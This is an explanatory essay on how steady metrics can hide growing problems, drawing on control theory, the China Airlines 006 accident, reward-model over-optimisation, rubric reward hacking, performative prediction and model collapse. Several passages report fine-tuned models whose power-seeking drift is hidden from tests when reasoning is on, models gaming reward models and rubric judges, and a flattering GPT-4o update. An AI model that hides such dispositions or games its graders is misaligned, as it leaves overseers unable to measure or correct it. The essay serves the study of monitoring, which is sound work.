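The operator can run p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + 0.5·|y(t)| alongside the system. If p starts 10 too low, it is at most about 0.05 too low after 50 steps. If the metric stays within 0.1 of its target, p settles at or below 0.5, so the hidden part ends up no larger than about 0.5. This bound depends on the coefficient 0.9, which does not appear in the metric. With 0.99 instead, the same flat metric gives a bound of 5, and with 1.01 it gives no bound.

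*From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (2026) shows that several notions of detectability are equivalent for finite-dimensional linear systems but not when the state has infinitely many dimensions, as the temperature along a rod does. A model stored on a computer has finitely many numbers, so the obstacle there is finding V.

### Full stability is stable outputs plus detectability

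A system can be input-output-to-state stable and still be unstable. *Notions of Input to Output Stability* gives the example ẋ = x with y = x, which has the property although its state grows exponentially. The output equals the state, so all of the growth is visible in the output.

For full stability the outputs have to be stable as well. Bachmann, Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko (2024), in *Characterization of input-to-output stability for infinite-dimensional systems*, prove this for a very general class of systems, extending an older result for ordinary differential equations. Call the state stable if a fading term for the starting point plus a term for the inputs bounds it, and call the output stable if the same kind of bound holds for y. Then the state is stable exactly when the output is stable and the system has the input-output-to-state property. (The equivalence also needs the output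 to be small whenever the state and input are, which is true of most sensible metrics.)

The proof that the two properties together are enough takes two steps. First, stable outputs limit how large the output can get from a given start. Putting that limit into the bound on the state shows that the state cannot grow without bound, but not yet that it shrinks, because the largest output so far may date from the first day. The second step therefore applies the bound on the state from half the elapsed time, t/2, instead of from the start. The state at t/2 is bounded, and its influence has had t/2 to fade. Every output since t/2 is small, because the outputs had already had t/2 to fade by then. As t grows, only the part due to outside inputs remains.

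A flat metric is evidence about the system's state only if someone has separately shown that the system is detectable. The inputs and outputs observed in a run then bound the state in that run. Guaranteeing a bound in future runs also requires stable outputs for every starting state and disturbance in the range considered, not just those already recorded.

An operator may not care about every state variable, however. In *Measurement to Error Stability*, Ingalls, Sontag and Wang study systems with two outputs, an error that must stay small and a measurement that someone can take. They ask whether a fading term and the largest measurement so far together bound the error. Such a bound holds if the error decays whenever it is large compared with the measurement. Bounding the error this way is a more realistic aim for an AI service than bounding every weight in a network.

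For the customer-service model, the error could be the number of customers who give up, and the measurement could be how far the resolution rate is from 60%. In the earlier example, the number who gave up more than tripled while the rate stayed the same. For the property to hold, something would have to bring that number back down even when the rate hasn't changed, such as staff who read customers' emails and correct the help articles. An operator could look for such a mechanism by introducing a known fault in a trial and checking whether the fault disappears or shows up in the rate.

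### An average that stays at 90%

Averages can hide change in a similar way. Suppose a model handles 1,000 conversations a week, 800 in English and 200 in other languages, and answers 90% of each group correctly. If the English rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points a week and the rate for other languages falls by 0.4, the overall rate stays at 90%.

| Week | English (800) | Other languages (200) | Average |
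|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | 92.5% | 80% | 90% |
| 50 | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The average is 0.8 times one rate plus 0.2 times the other, so a 1-point rise in the first offsets a 4-point fall in the second. The average stays flat as long as the two rates move in opposite directions in that 1-to-4 ratio.

A high average limits how low any one group's rate can be, because the rate for the remaining conversations cannot exceed 100%. If a group makes up a share w of conversations and the average is m, the group's rate is at least (m − (1 − w))/w. With an average of 90%, a group that makes up half the conversations must have a rate of at least 80%, and one that makes up a fifth must have a rate of at least 50%. The rate for a group that makes up a tenth or less could be zero.

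Tracking the smaller group separately makes the change visible, but the measurements are noisier. With 200 conversations a week, chance alone gives the group's rate a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a fall of 0.4 points a week starts to stand out after about ten weeks. If the company split its conversations into 20 groups of 50, the standard deviation in each would be 4.2 points. Splitting also helps only if someone thought to define the group whose behaviour is changing.

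An overall score can also stay flat while one kind of behaviour changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model further on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dimensions of alignment. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. On one dimension, the share of answers that declined unneeded resources or influence fell by about 18 points. With new questions the fall was 12 points, so the first figure was probably too high, but an overall score would have hidden a fall of either size.

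### When the record fits both drift and no drift

The company in this example could recover the group rates from its own logs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which even the complete record is not enough. The record is everything the system can read, including its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. Suppose two permitted runs produce the same record, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

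The paper's example is a coding agent told to update service A, which it reaches through an alias. The alias leads to service A in one environment and to service B in another, but the agent receives the same responses in both, so no one can tell from its logs which service it changed. An authenticated identity for the target would distinguish the two cases.

The argument is valid, and its proof takes a few lines. Its conclusion depends on the premise that such a pair of runs exists. Li, Liu and colleagues say that this must be shown for each deployment, and that a goal set from outside does not by itself create such a pair. The two-part system satisfies the premise if its record contains only y, since x₂ can start at 0 or at 1. The earlier refund example satisfies it too, because the policy change did not affect the model's record.

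The argument rules out only a monitor that is right in every permitted run. It allows one that catches 99% of drift, or one that abstains when the record is ambiguous. It also counts any nonzero distance from the goal as drift, and allowing a tolerance can change the conclusion. If x₂ starts between 0 and 1 and shrinks by 1% a day, it is below 0.03 after a year in every run. With a tolerance of 0.03, all runs with the same record then get the same verdict, and the problem disappears without any new measurement. The operator has to know the rule for x₂ to conclude this, which is again detectability.

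The argument also doesn't show that the missing information has to come from a person. An automatic check of the help articles against the current refund policy would settle the refund case. Li, Liu and colleagues agree that such checks can be automated. Their claim that human judgment can't be eliminated depends on a separate premise, that people or institutions must have the authority to set and revise the goal.

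### Whether more signals show more of the state

If a record is not enough, operators can add measurements. Besides group scores, they can run behavioural tests for particular faults or measure the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while processing text.

Kaplan's main experiment compares these using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of it (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. Kaplan ran the test with reasoning switched on and off.

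The activation measure comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. To find a direction for a trait such as power-seeking, they give the original model some system prompts that embody the trait and others that contradict it. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. They then run a changed model on 115 neutral prompts and calculate how far its average activation has moved along that direction.

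| Share of harmful answers in training | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

All changes are measured against a copy that Kaplan trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the test could usually detect a change of about 3 points, so the flat result up to 75% was not due to an insensitive test. With the same weights, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

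Switching off reasoning does not change the weights, only what the tester can see of them. The hidden displacement persists until somebody changes the weights. The system is therefore not detectable from the score with reasoning on, and that score can stay flat despite a large displacement for as long as the model is in use. An operator who later shortens or disables reasoning to save money would expose the displacement. In a follow-up test at 75%, the score fell by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 with just 256 tokens of it. Kaplan does not know why reasoning has this effect. It may be partly because the training examples contained no reasoning, and so mostly changed how the model answers directly.

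The activation reading moved long before the score with reasoning on, but it also moved for harmless reasons. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, and the model did not become less aligned on the test. An operator who saw only the reading would know that the model had changed, but not whether the change was bad. Kaplan had to compare the model with a matched copy to isolate the effect of the harmful answers. Even the readings of two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. The experiment covers one small reasoning model, so it is unclear whether as much is hidden in larger ones.

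Nghiem and colleagues made such readings more informative by combining seven traits. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted a statistical monitor that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from training sets not used in the fitting. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitors missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, they raised the alarm by the time the behavioural test crossed the threshold.

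Nearly half of those checkpoints were dangerous. If only one in 1,000 were, a false-alarm rate of 2% would mean about 20 false alarms for each real case. That may be acceptable, because Nghiem and colleagues intend an alarm to prompt a full behavioural test, not to be the final judgement. They also warn that the monitor may need recalibrating when the model, training method or length of training changes.

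A correlation between a reading and bad behaviour could break down in new conditions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer stronger evidence that some internal directions affect behaviour. They found a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that was more active in every misaligned version they examined. Pushing the original model's activations in that direction made its answers misaligned, and pushing misaligned versions the other way suppressed the behaviour. The feature sometimes predicted misalignment before any appeared in answers to their sampled test questions.

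Even so, a few directions are a small part of the state. In Llama 3.1 8B, seven readings leave at least 4,089 of the 4,096 directions at each layer unmeasured at any one moment. Fine-tuning may not use most of them. Nghiem and colleagues found that five directions accounted for at least 97% of the variation in how their training runs moved each model's average activations. But they used only four training sets, which in itself limits how many directions could show up. The size of a movement is also a poor guide to its harm. Two of their Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full set of seven readings distinguished them.

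## How correction and optimisation keep a metric steady while trouble grows

Many systems contain a mechanism that keeps a metric at its target. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft level, and an AI service retries requests that fail. When the mechanism works well, the metric stays flat even as the underlying disturbance grows, and the growth shows up only in how much the mechanism has to correct. Training can also make a metric misleading, because a model may learn to raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

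### A controller that adds up past error

Integral control is a standard way to hold a quantity at its target. The controller keeps a running total of past error and applies a correction proportional to that total, so even a small persistent error makes the correction grow until the error disappears.

Let x be a metric with a target of zero, u the correction and d a disturbance:

dx/dt = −x + u + d,  du/dt = −x.

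The term −x in the first equation is the system's own restoring force. If d is constant, u settles at −d and x returns to zero. Suppose instead that d starts at zero and grows by 0.01 a day, and that u must stay between −1 and 1.

| Day | Disturbance d | Correction u | Metric x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 110 | 1.10 | −1 | 0.09 |
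| 150 | 1.50 | −1 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 2.00 | −1 | 0.99 |

The metric settles at 0.01 because at that level u changes by 0.01 a day, just fast enough to keep up with d. It therefore reflects how fast the disturbance is growing, not how large it has become. On day 101 the correction reaches its limit, and x starts to climb by 0.01 a day, as it would have from the start without a controller.

A stronger controller makes the metric flatter, but the correction doesn't last any longer. With du/dt = −10x, the metric stays at 0.001, but u still reaches its limit just after day 100. The system also becomes more fragile over time. With the weaker controller, if someone switched the correction off on day 90, x would jump from 0.01 to about 0.88 within three days.

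In principle, an operator could detect the problem from the metric's record, since u is minus the sum of all past values of x. Adding up 100 daily readings of 0.01 would show that the correction was nearly exhausted. But if each reading had an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum would be uncertain by 0.5, so it is much easier to record u directly.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet lost power in its outer right-hand engine. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left to keep the wings nearly level. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these readings from the flight recorder:

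| Time | Roll angle | Control wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 2° left | 7° left |
| 10:13:05 | 3° left | about 20° left |
| 10:13:43 | about 3° left | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit |
| 10:13:58 | level | about 22.9° left |
| 10:14:33 | 23° right | 22° left |
| 10:14:50 | 64° right | 20° left |

In the first 73 seconds, the roll angle changed by about one degree while the wheel moved to its limit. In the next 67 seconds, the aircraft rolled to 64°. The captain then disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

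The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel's position would have shown the crew that the situation was getting worse, but the captain was not holding the wheel and pilots do not regularly check its position. Masking is only part of the explanation, because the instruments showed a growing bank for almost a minute before the captain took over. The board gave his preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor those instruments as the probable cause, and reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

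The procedure for this situation in Boeing's training manual was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disengage the autopilot. The pilot uses the wheel's position to gauge how much the autopilot is correcting, and shifts that correction to the rudder, which can sustain it, before the autopilot disengages.

Researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations and technical systems cope with surprises, call this pattern decompensation. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt as challenges cascade. Compensation at first hides a growing disturbance, then runs out, and performance collapses. They illustrate their patterns with urban fire-fighting and crisis management, where people make the corrections and can compensate only while enough of them are free.

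### Retries, fallback models and human edits

AI services have many correctors of this kind. Software retries failed requests, a fallback model takes over when the main one fails, filters block bad answers, and staff edit drafts. Any of these can hold a success rate steady while the number of problems it has to correct rises. There are few published measurements of this in deployed AI services, so the argument is based mostly on how the mechanism works.

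Suppose a service checks each answer automatically and tries again if the answer fails, up to four attempts in all. The check accepts every correct answer but also misses one wrong answer in ten. If attempts are independent, the figures are:

| Wrong answers per attempt | Requests that need a retry | Requests that end in an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 99.99% | 1.1% |
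| 20% | 18% | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 27% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 36% | 98.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 95.9% | 9.1% |

When the model's error rate triples from 10% to 30%, the retry rate also triples, but the success rate falls by only half a point. Real failures are often not independent, since a model that gets a question wrong once may get it wrong every time. Retries then help less, and the success rate falls sooner.

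Human correction has a harder limit. Suppose staff can fix 150 wrong answers a week, and the number of wrong answers starts at 50 a week and rises by two each week. Customers see none of them for 50 weeks. After that, the number reaching customers grows by two each week. If the company cut the editing team in week 40 because customers rarely complained, the effect would be like switching off the controller on day 90.

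An operator can record the retry rate, the share of traffic on the fallback model, the share of answers blocked and the number of edits, and compare each with its limit. These numbers need some interpretation, since edits may rise because reviewers have become stricter, or fall because they have started approving drafts without reading them. The numbers also cover only the faults that a corrector notices. In the earlier refund example, the answers were wrong but nothing rejected them, so retries would have stayed flat along with the resolution rate.

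Retrying also favours answers that pass the check over correct ones, because wrong answers that the check misses never trigger a retry (see the last column of the table). Training a model to pass the check creates the same bias far more strongly.

### When the metric is the training target

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answer they would prefer. Its score for each answer is a proxy for quality. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises that score but lowers the quality.

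Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

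The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,  R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n case, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

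Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold rewards and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, the data contain too little information for more optimisation to raise this ceiling. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%. In the experiments, the peak gold reward also grew very slowly with the amount of data. The ceiling explains why gains run out, but it doesn't explain why quality falls. With the ideal proxy in their proof, which is the best estimate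 of quality given the data, optimisation does no harm.

Another common method replaces the reward model with a judge, a language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way. Every 20 steps, the judge that supplied the training reward and a stronger judge both graded the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

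The training reward, which a developer would normally watch, averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science between steps 400 and 600. It was also nearly useless for comparing runs. When Yang and colleagues removed a random half of the criteria at each step to keep the model from relying on any one of them, the stronger judge's average score in that period rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The training reward changed by less than a point, and in medicine it was slightly lower for the better run. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and could not make them start to fall.

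A score near its maximum may stop guiding the model. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases. Those answers have the same rubric score, but they can still differ on other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty. The model's behaviour can therefore keep changing while its rubric score stays at the top.

A better judge helps, but it can only apply the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured trouble as the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Yet the three judges preferred the model trained under the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric,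 and preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When the model was trained with the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' score peaked. The training reward, however, was still rising at or near the end.

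Developers commonly limit how far training moves a model from the original, but quality can fall while the model is still close to it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Its KL divergence from the original was still below 0.01. The paper also reports that, over the whole of training, 141 answers in a larger set of 320 questions went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. A related failure reached the public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

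### When a correlated metric is safe to optimise

Optimising a metric that remains correlated with the goal is sometimes harmless. If the metric is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks answers correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, so selecting the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Independent, normally distributed noise is also fairly benign. If the goal and noise are both normal and the metric's correlation with the goal is 0.9, each extra point on the metric still brings 0.81 points of the goal on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise cannot explain the fall they observed. They suspect that optimisation led to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

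The trouble is that people measure the correlation on ordinary answers, whereas optimisation seeks out unusual ones. Suppose the quality of 99% of a model's answers varies normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric scores these answers perfectly. The other 1% contain a trick, such as a confident claim to have met every criterion, which earns a score of 5 although their quality is −1. Across all answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.85. Selecting the highest-scoring answer gives these averages:

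| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | Quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

Among ten answers there is usually no trick, so selection helps. Among 1,000 there is almost always at least one, and it wins.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of selecting on a metric depends on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. If large errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed noise, the correlation between metric and goal among the highest-scoring options fades very slowly. If large errors are common enough, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation becomes negative. For errors of the second kind, they suggest that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting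 no more tightly than about the top half, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when large values of both the goal and the error are rare, but they give an example of over-optimisation when large errors are common.

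Correlation does support a guarantee for mild optimisation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that has correlation r with the true reward under the model's original behaviour, and prove a lower bound on the true reward after optimisation. For single answers, with both rewards scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the original behaviour, such a bound is

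gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

Here χ² measures how far the behaviour has moved. If optimisation makes an answer w times as likely as before, χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the original answers. The bound holds because the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward has standard deviation √(1 − r²), and a move of size χ² can raise that part's average by at most √χ² standard deviations.

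In the example, choosing from 10 answers guarantees a gain of at least 0.63, and the actual gain is 1.31. Choosing from 100 guarantees a gain of only 0.01, and the actual gain is 0.29. With 1,000, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.02, and the actual loss is 0.99. The correlation is 0.85 in all three cases, so an operator also has to know how far optimisation has moved the model. Measuring the correlation again on the chosen answers may not help, because at 1,000 nearly all of them score exactly 5, and a constant score can't correlate with quality. Someone would have to grade a sample of these answers without the metric to discover that their average quality is −1.

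## When retraining loops settle, and when they settle in the wrong place

Companies retrain models repeatedly, often on data that earlier versions influenced. For example, a bank's credit model affects which customers get loans and on what terms, and the bank then retrains it on how those loans turned out. Similarly, a language model writes web pages that its successor learns from. We can treat this cycle, called a retraining loop, as a dynamical system whose state is the model and whose time step is one round of retraining.

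### Why a contraction has to converge

Write θ for the model's parameters and G for one round of retraining, so that θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)). G is a contraction if there is a fixed number k below 1 such that, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance(G(θ), G(θ′)) ≤ k · distance(θ, θ′).

Applied to two consecutive models, this means each step is at most k times as long as the one before. If the latest step has length s, the later steps together are at most s(k + k² + k³ + …) = s·k/(1 − k). That total is finite, so the models converge to some θ*, and retraining leaves θ* unchanged. There is only one such point, because if there were two, retraining would have to bring them closer together, which is impossible if it leaves both unchanged. The distance to θ* is also a Lyapunov function, since each round reduces it to at most k times its previous value.

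The steps of the logarithm in the first section also shrink, but the ratio of each step to the one before approaches 1, so no fixed k below 1 bounds it. An operator who knows k can use the size of the last step to limit how far the model still has to move. If k is 0.9 and the model moved by 0.01 in the last round, it is within 0.09 of its final position. If k is 0.999, the model could still move by almost 10 after the same step.

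### When the data respond to the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a condition under which retraining is a contraction. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their framework, deploying a model θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the next model is the one with the lowest average loss on that data. The condition uses three numbers:

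- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the model. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl with a well-defined bottom.

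If two models differ by δ, their data differ by at most εδ, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεδ. If the loss has curvature at least γ, this moves its minimum by at most βεδ/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, so it converges if ε < γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 2% of applicants would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.8 points to the default rate. The bank retrains by minimising squared error, so its next prediction is the default rate it has just observed. For squared error β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 0.8.

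| Round | Predicted default rate | Observed default rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 7.9% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.3% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.02 |

The loop converges to a default rate of 10%. As the default rate nearly triples, an analyst tracking the gap between predictions and outcomes would see the model become almost perfectly calibrated.

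A prediction of 10% is also not the best by the bank's own measure. Its squared error is 0.09, while a model that always predicted zero risk would have an error of only 0.02, because interest rates would stay low and few people would default. Retraining would not keep the prediction at zero, since the bank would observe 2% defaults and raise it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, and performatively optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. They prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is reassuring when ε is small, but in the bank example it is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

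An app that forecasts the delay on a motorway can create a loop that doesn't converge, because a higher forecast makes more drivers take another road. Suppose the actual delay is 44 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast, and the app uses each delay as its next forecast. A forecast of 20 minutes would be right, but a forecast of 21 produces a delay of 18.8, and a forecast of 18.8 produces a delay of 21.4. Each round multiplies the error by 1.2 until round 17, when the forecast starts alternating between 0 and 44 minutes because a delay can't be negative. Yet the average of any two consecutive forecasts stays between 18 and 22 minutes, so a chart that combined two rounds in each point would look fairly flat.

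A retraining loop converges more easily when less of the data responds to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data does not respond, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − α. If a fifth of the app's data came from drivers who ignored the forecast, the factor would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 and the loop would converge, though slowly.

Large neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining fails to converge when any one of the conditions is missing. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without a convex loss, but needs a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. An operator would have to check such an assumption by changing the model and measuring how much the data change.

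### A Gaussian that learns from itself

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. The simplest case replaces the language model with a Gaussian, or normal distribution, that starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each round draws 100 samples from the current distribution and uses their mean and variance to define the next one. The variance calculation divides by 99 instead of 100 so that the estimate is right on average. No real data enters after the first round.

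On average, each new distribution in this loop has the same mean and variance as the last, so nothing corrects an error once it has occurred.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation about 0.14. In a typical run the variance still shrinks, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The factor's logarithm averages about −1/99, so the median variance after n rounds is roughly exp(−n/99) times its starting value.

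The mean also takes a random step in each round, with a standard deviation of one tenth of the current spread. The steps shrink as the spread does. Along the median path, the variances of the steps add up to (1 + e^(−1/99) + e^(−2/99) + …)/100, which is about 1. The mean therefore drifts by about one original standard deviation and then stops moving.

| Round | Median variance | Typical next step of the mean | Squared error of the mean, averaged over all runs |
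|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.0064 | 0.008 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0006 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.000004 | 20 |

The system in the second and third columns converges in the sense that it settles on a single number. That number is usually wrong, and the system has lost all the variety of the original data. This is the clearest case of variance and accuracy falling together.

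The last column seems to contradict the claim that the mean freezes. It reflects a theorem that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without bound. For one-dimensional Gaussians, this squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

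Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, proves that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every run, while the average squared error of the mean grows without limit, reaching n/100 after n rounds of 100 samples. Both results are true because the average covers all possible runs, including a few in which the variance grows very large before it collapses and the mean moves a long way in that time. The average variance over all runs stays at exactly 1 in every round, even though the median variance is 0.00004 by round 1,000.

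If we treat the rounds as continuous time, the mean's final position closely follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Half of all runs end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the truth, one in 20 ends more than 4.3 away, and one in 100 ends about 10 or more away. Because this distribution has infinite variance, the average squared error across runs can grow forever even though the mean settles in every run.

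*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) correctly says that the expected distance between the original and fitted distributions grows because the mean wanders, not because variance is lost. It also says that the variance's contribution to that distance goes to zero, but the contribution settles at a positive value, because the original distribution still has its spread and the fitted one has none.

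Ott also shows that the variance avoids collapse only if the sample sizes M₁, M₂, … grow fast enough for 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + … to have a finite sum. Ott illustrates this with a simulation that uses 20 + i·log i samples in round i. The sum for these sample sizes is infinite, so by Ott's theorem the variance eventually collapses. Ott saw almost no collapse in 2,000 rounds and took this as confirmation, but no simulation of this kind could have revealed the mistake, because the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm. It reaches about 1.4 after 2,000 rounds and would need trillions of rounds to double.

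### Language models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, using Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue passages from the articles, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations.

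With no real data after the first generation, the models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. The models generated more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also a growing tail of text that the original would hardly ever have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits of different colours.

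Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of these experiments, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That would mean the loop had settled in the wrong place rather than diverged. Nine generations are too few to tell whether it would settle or diverge in the long run.

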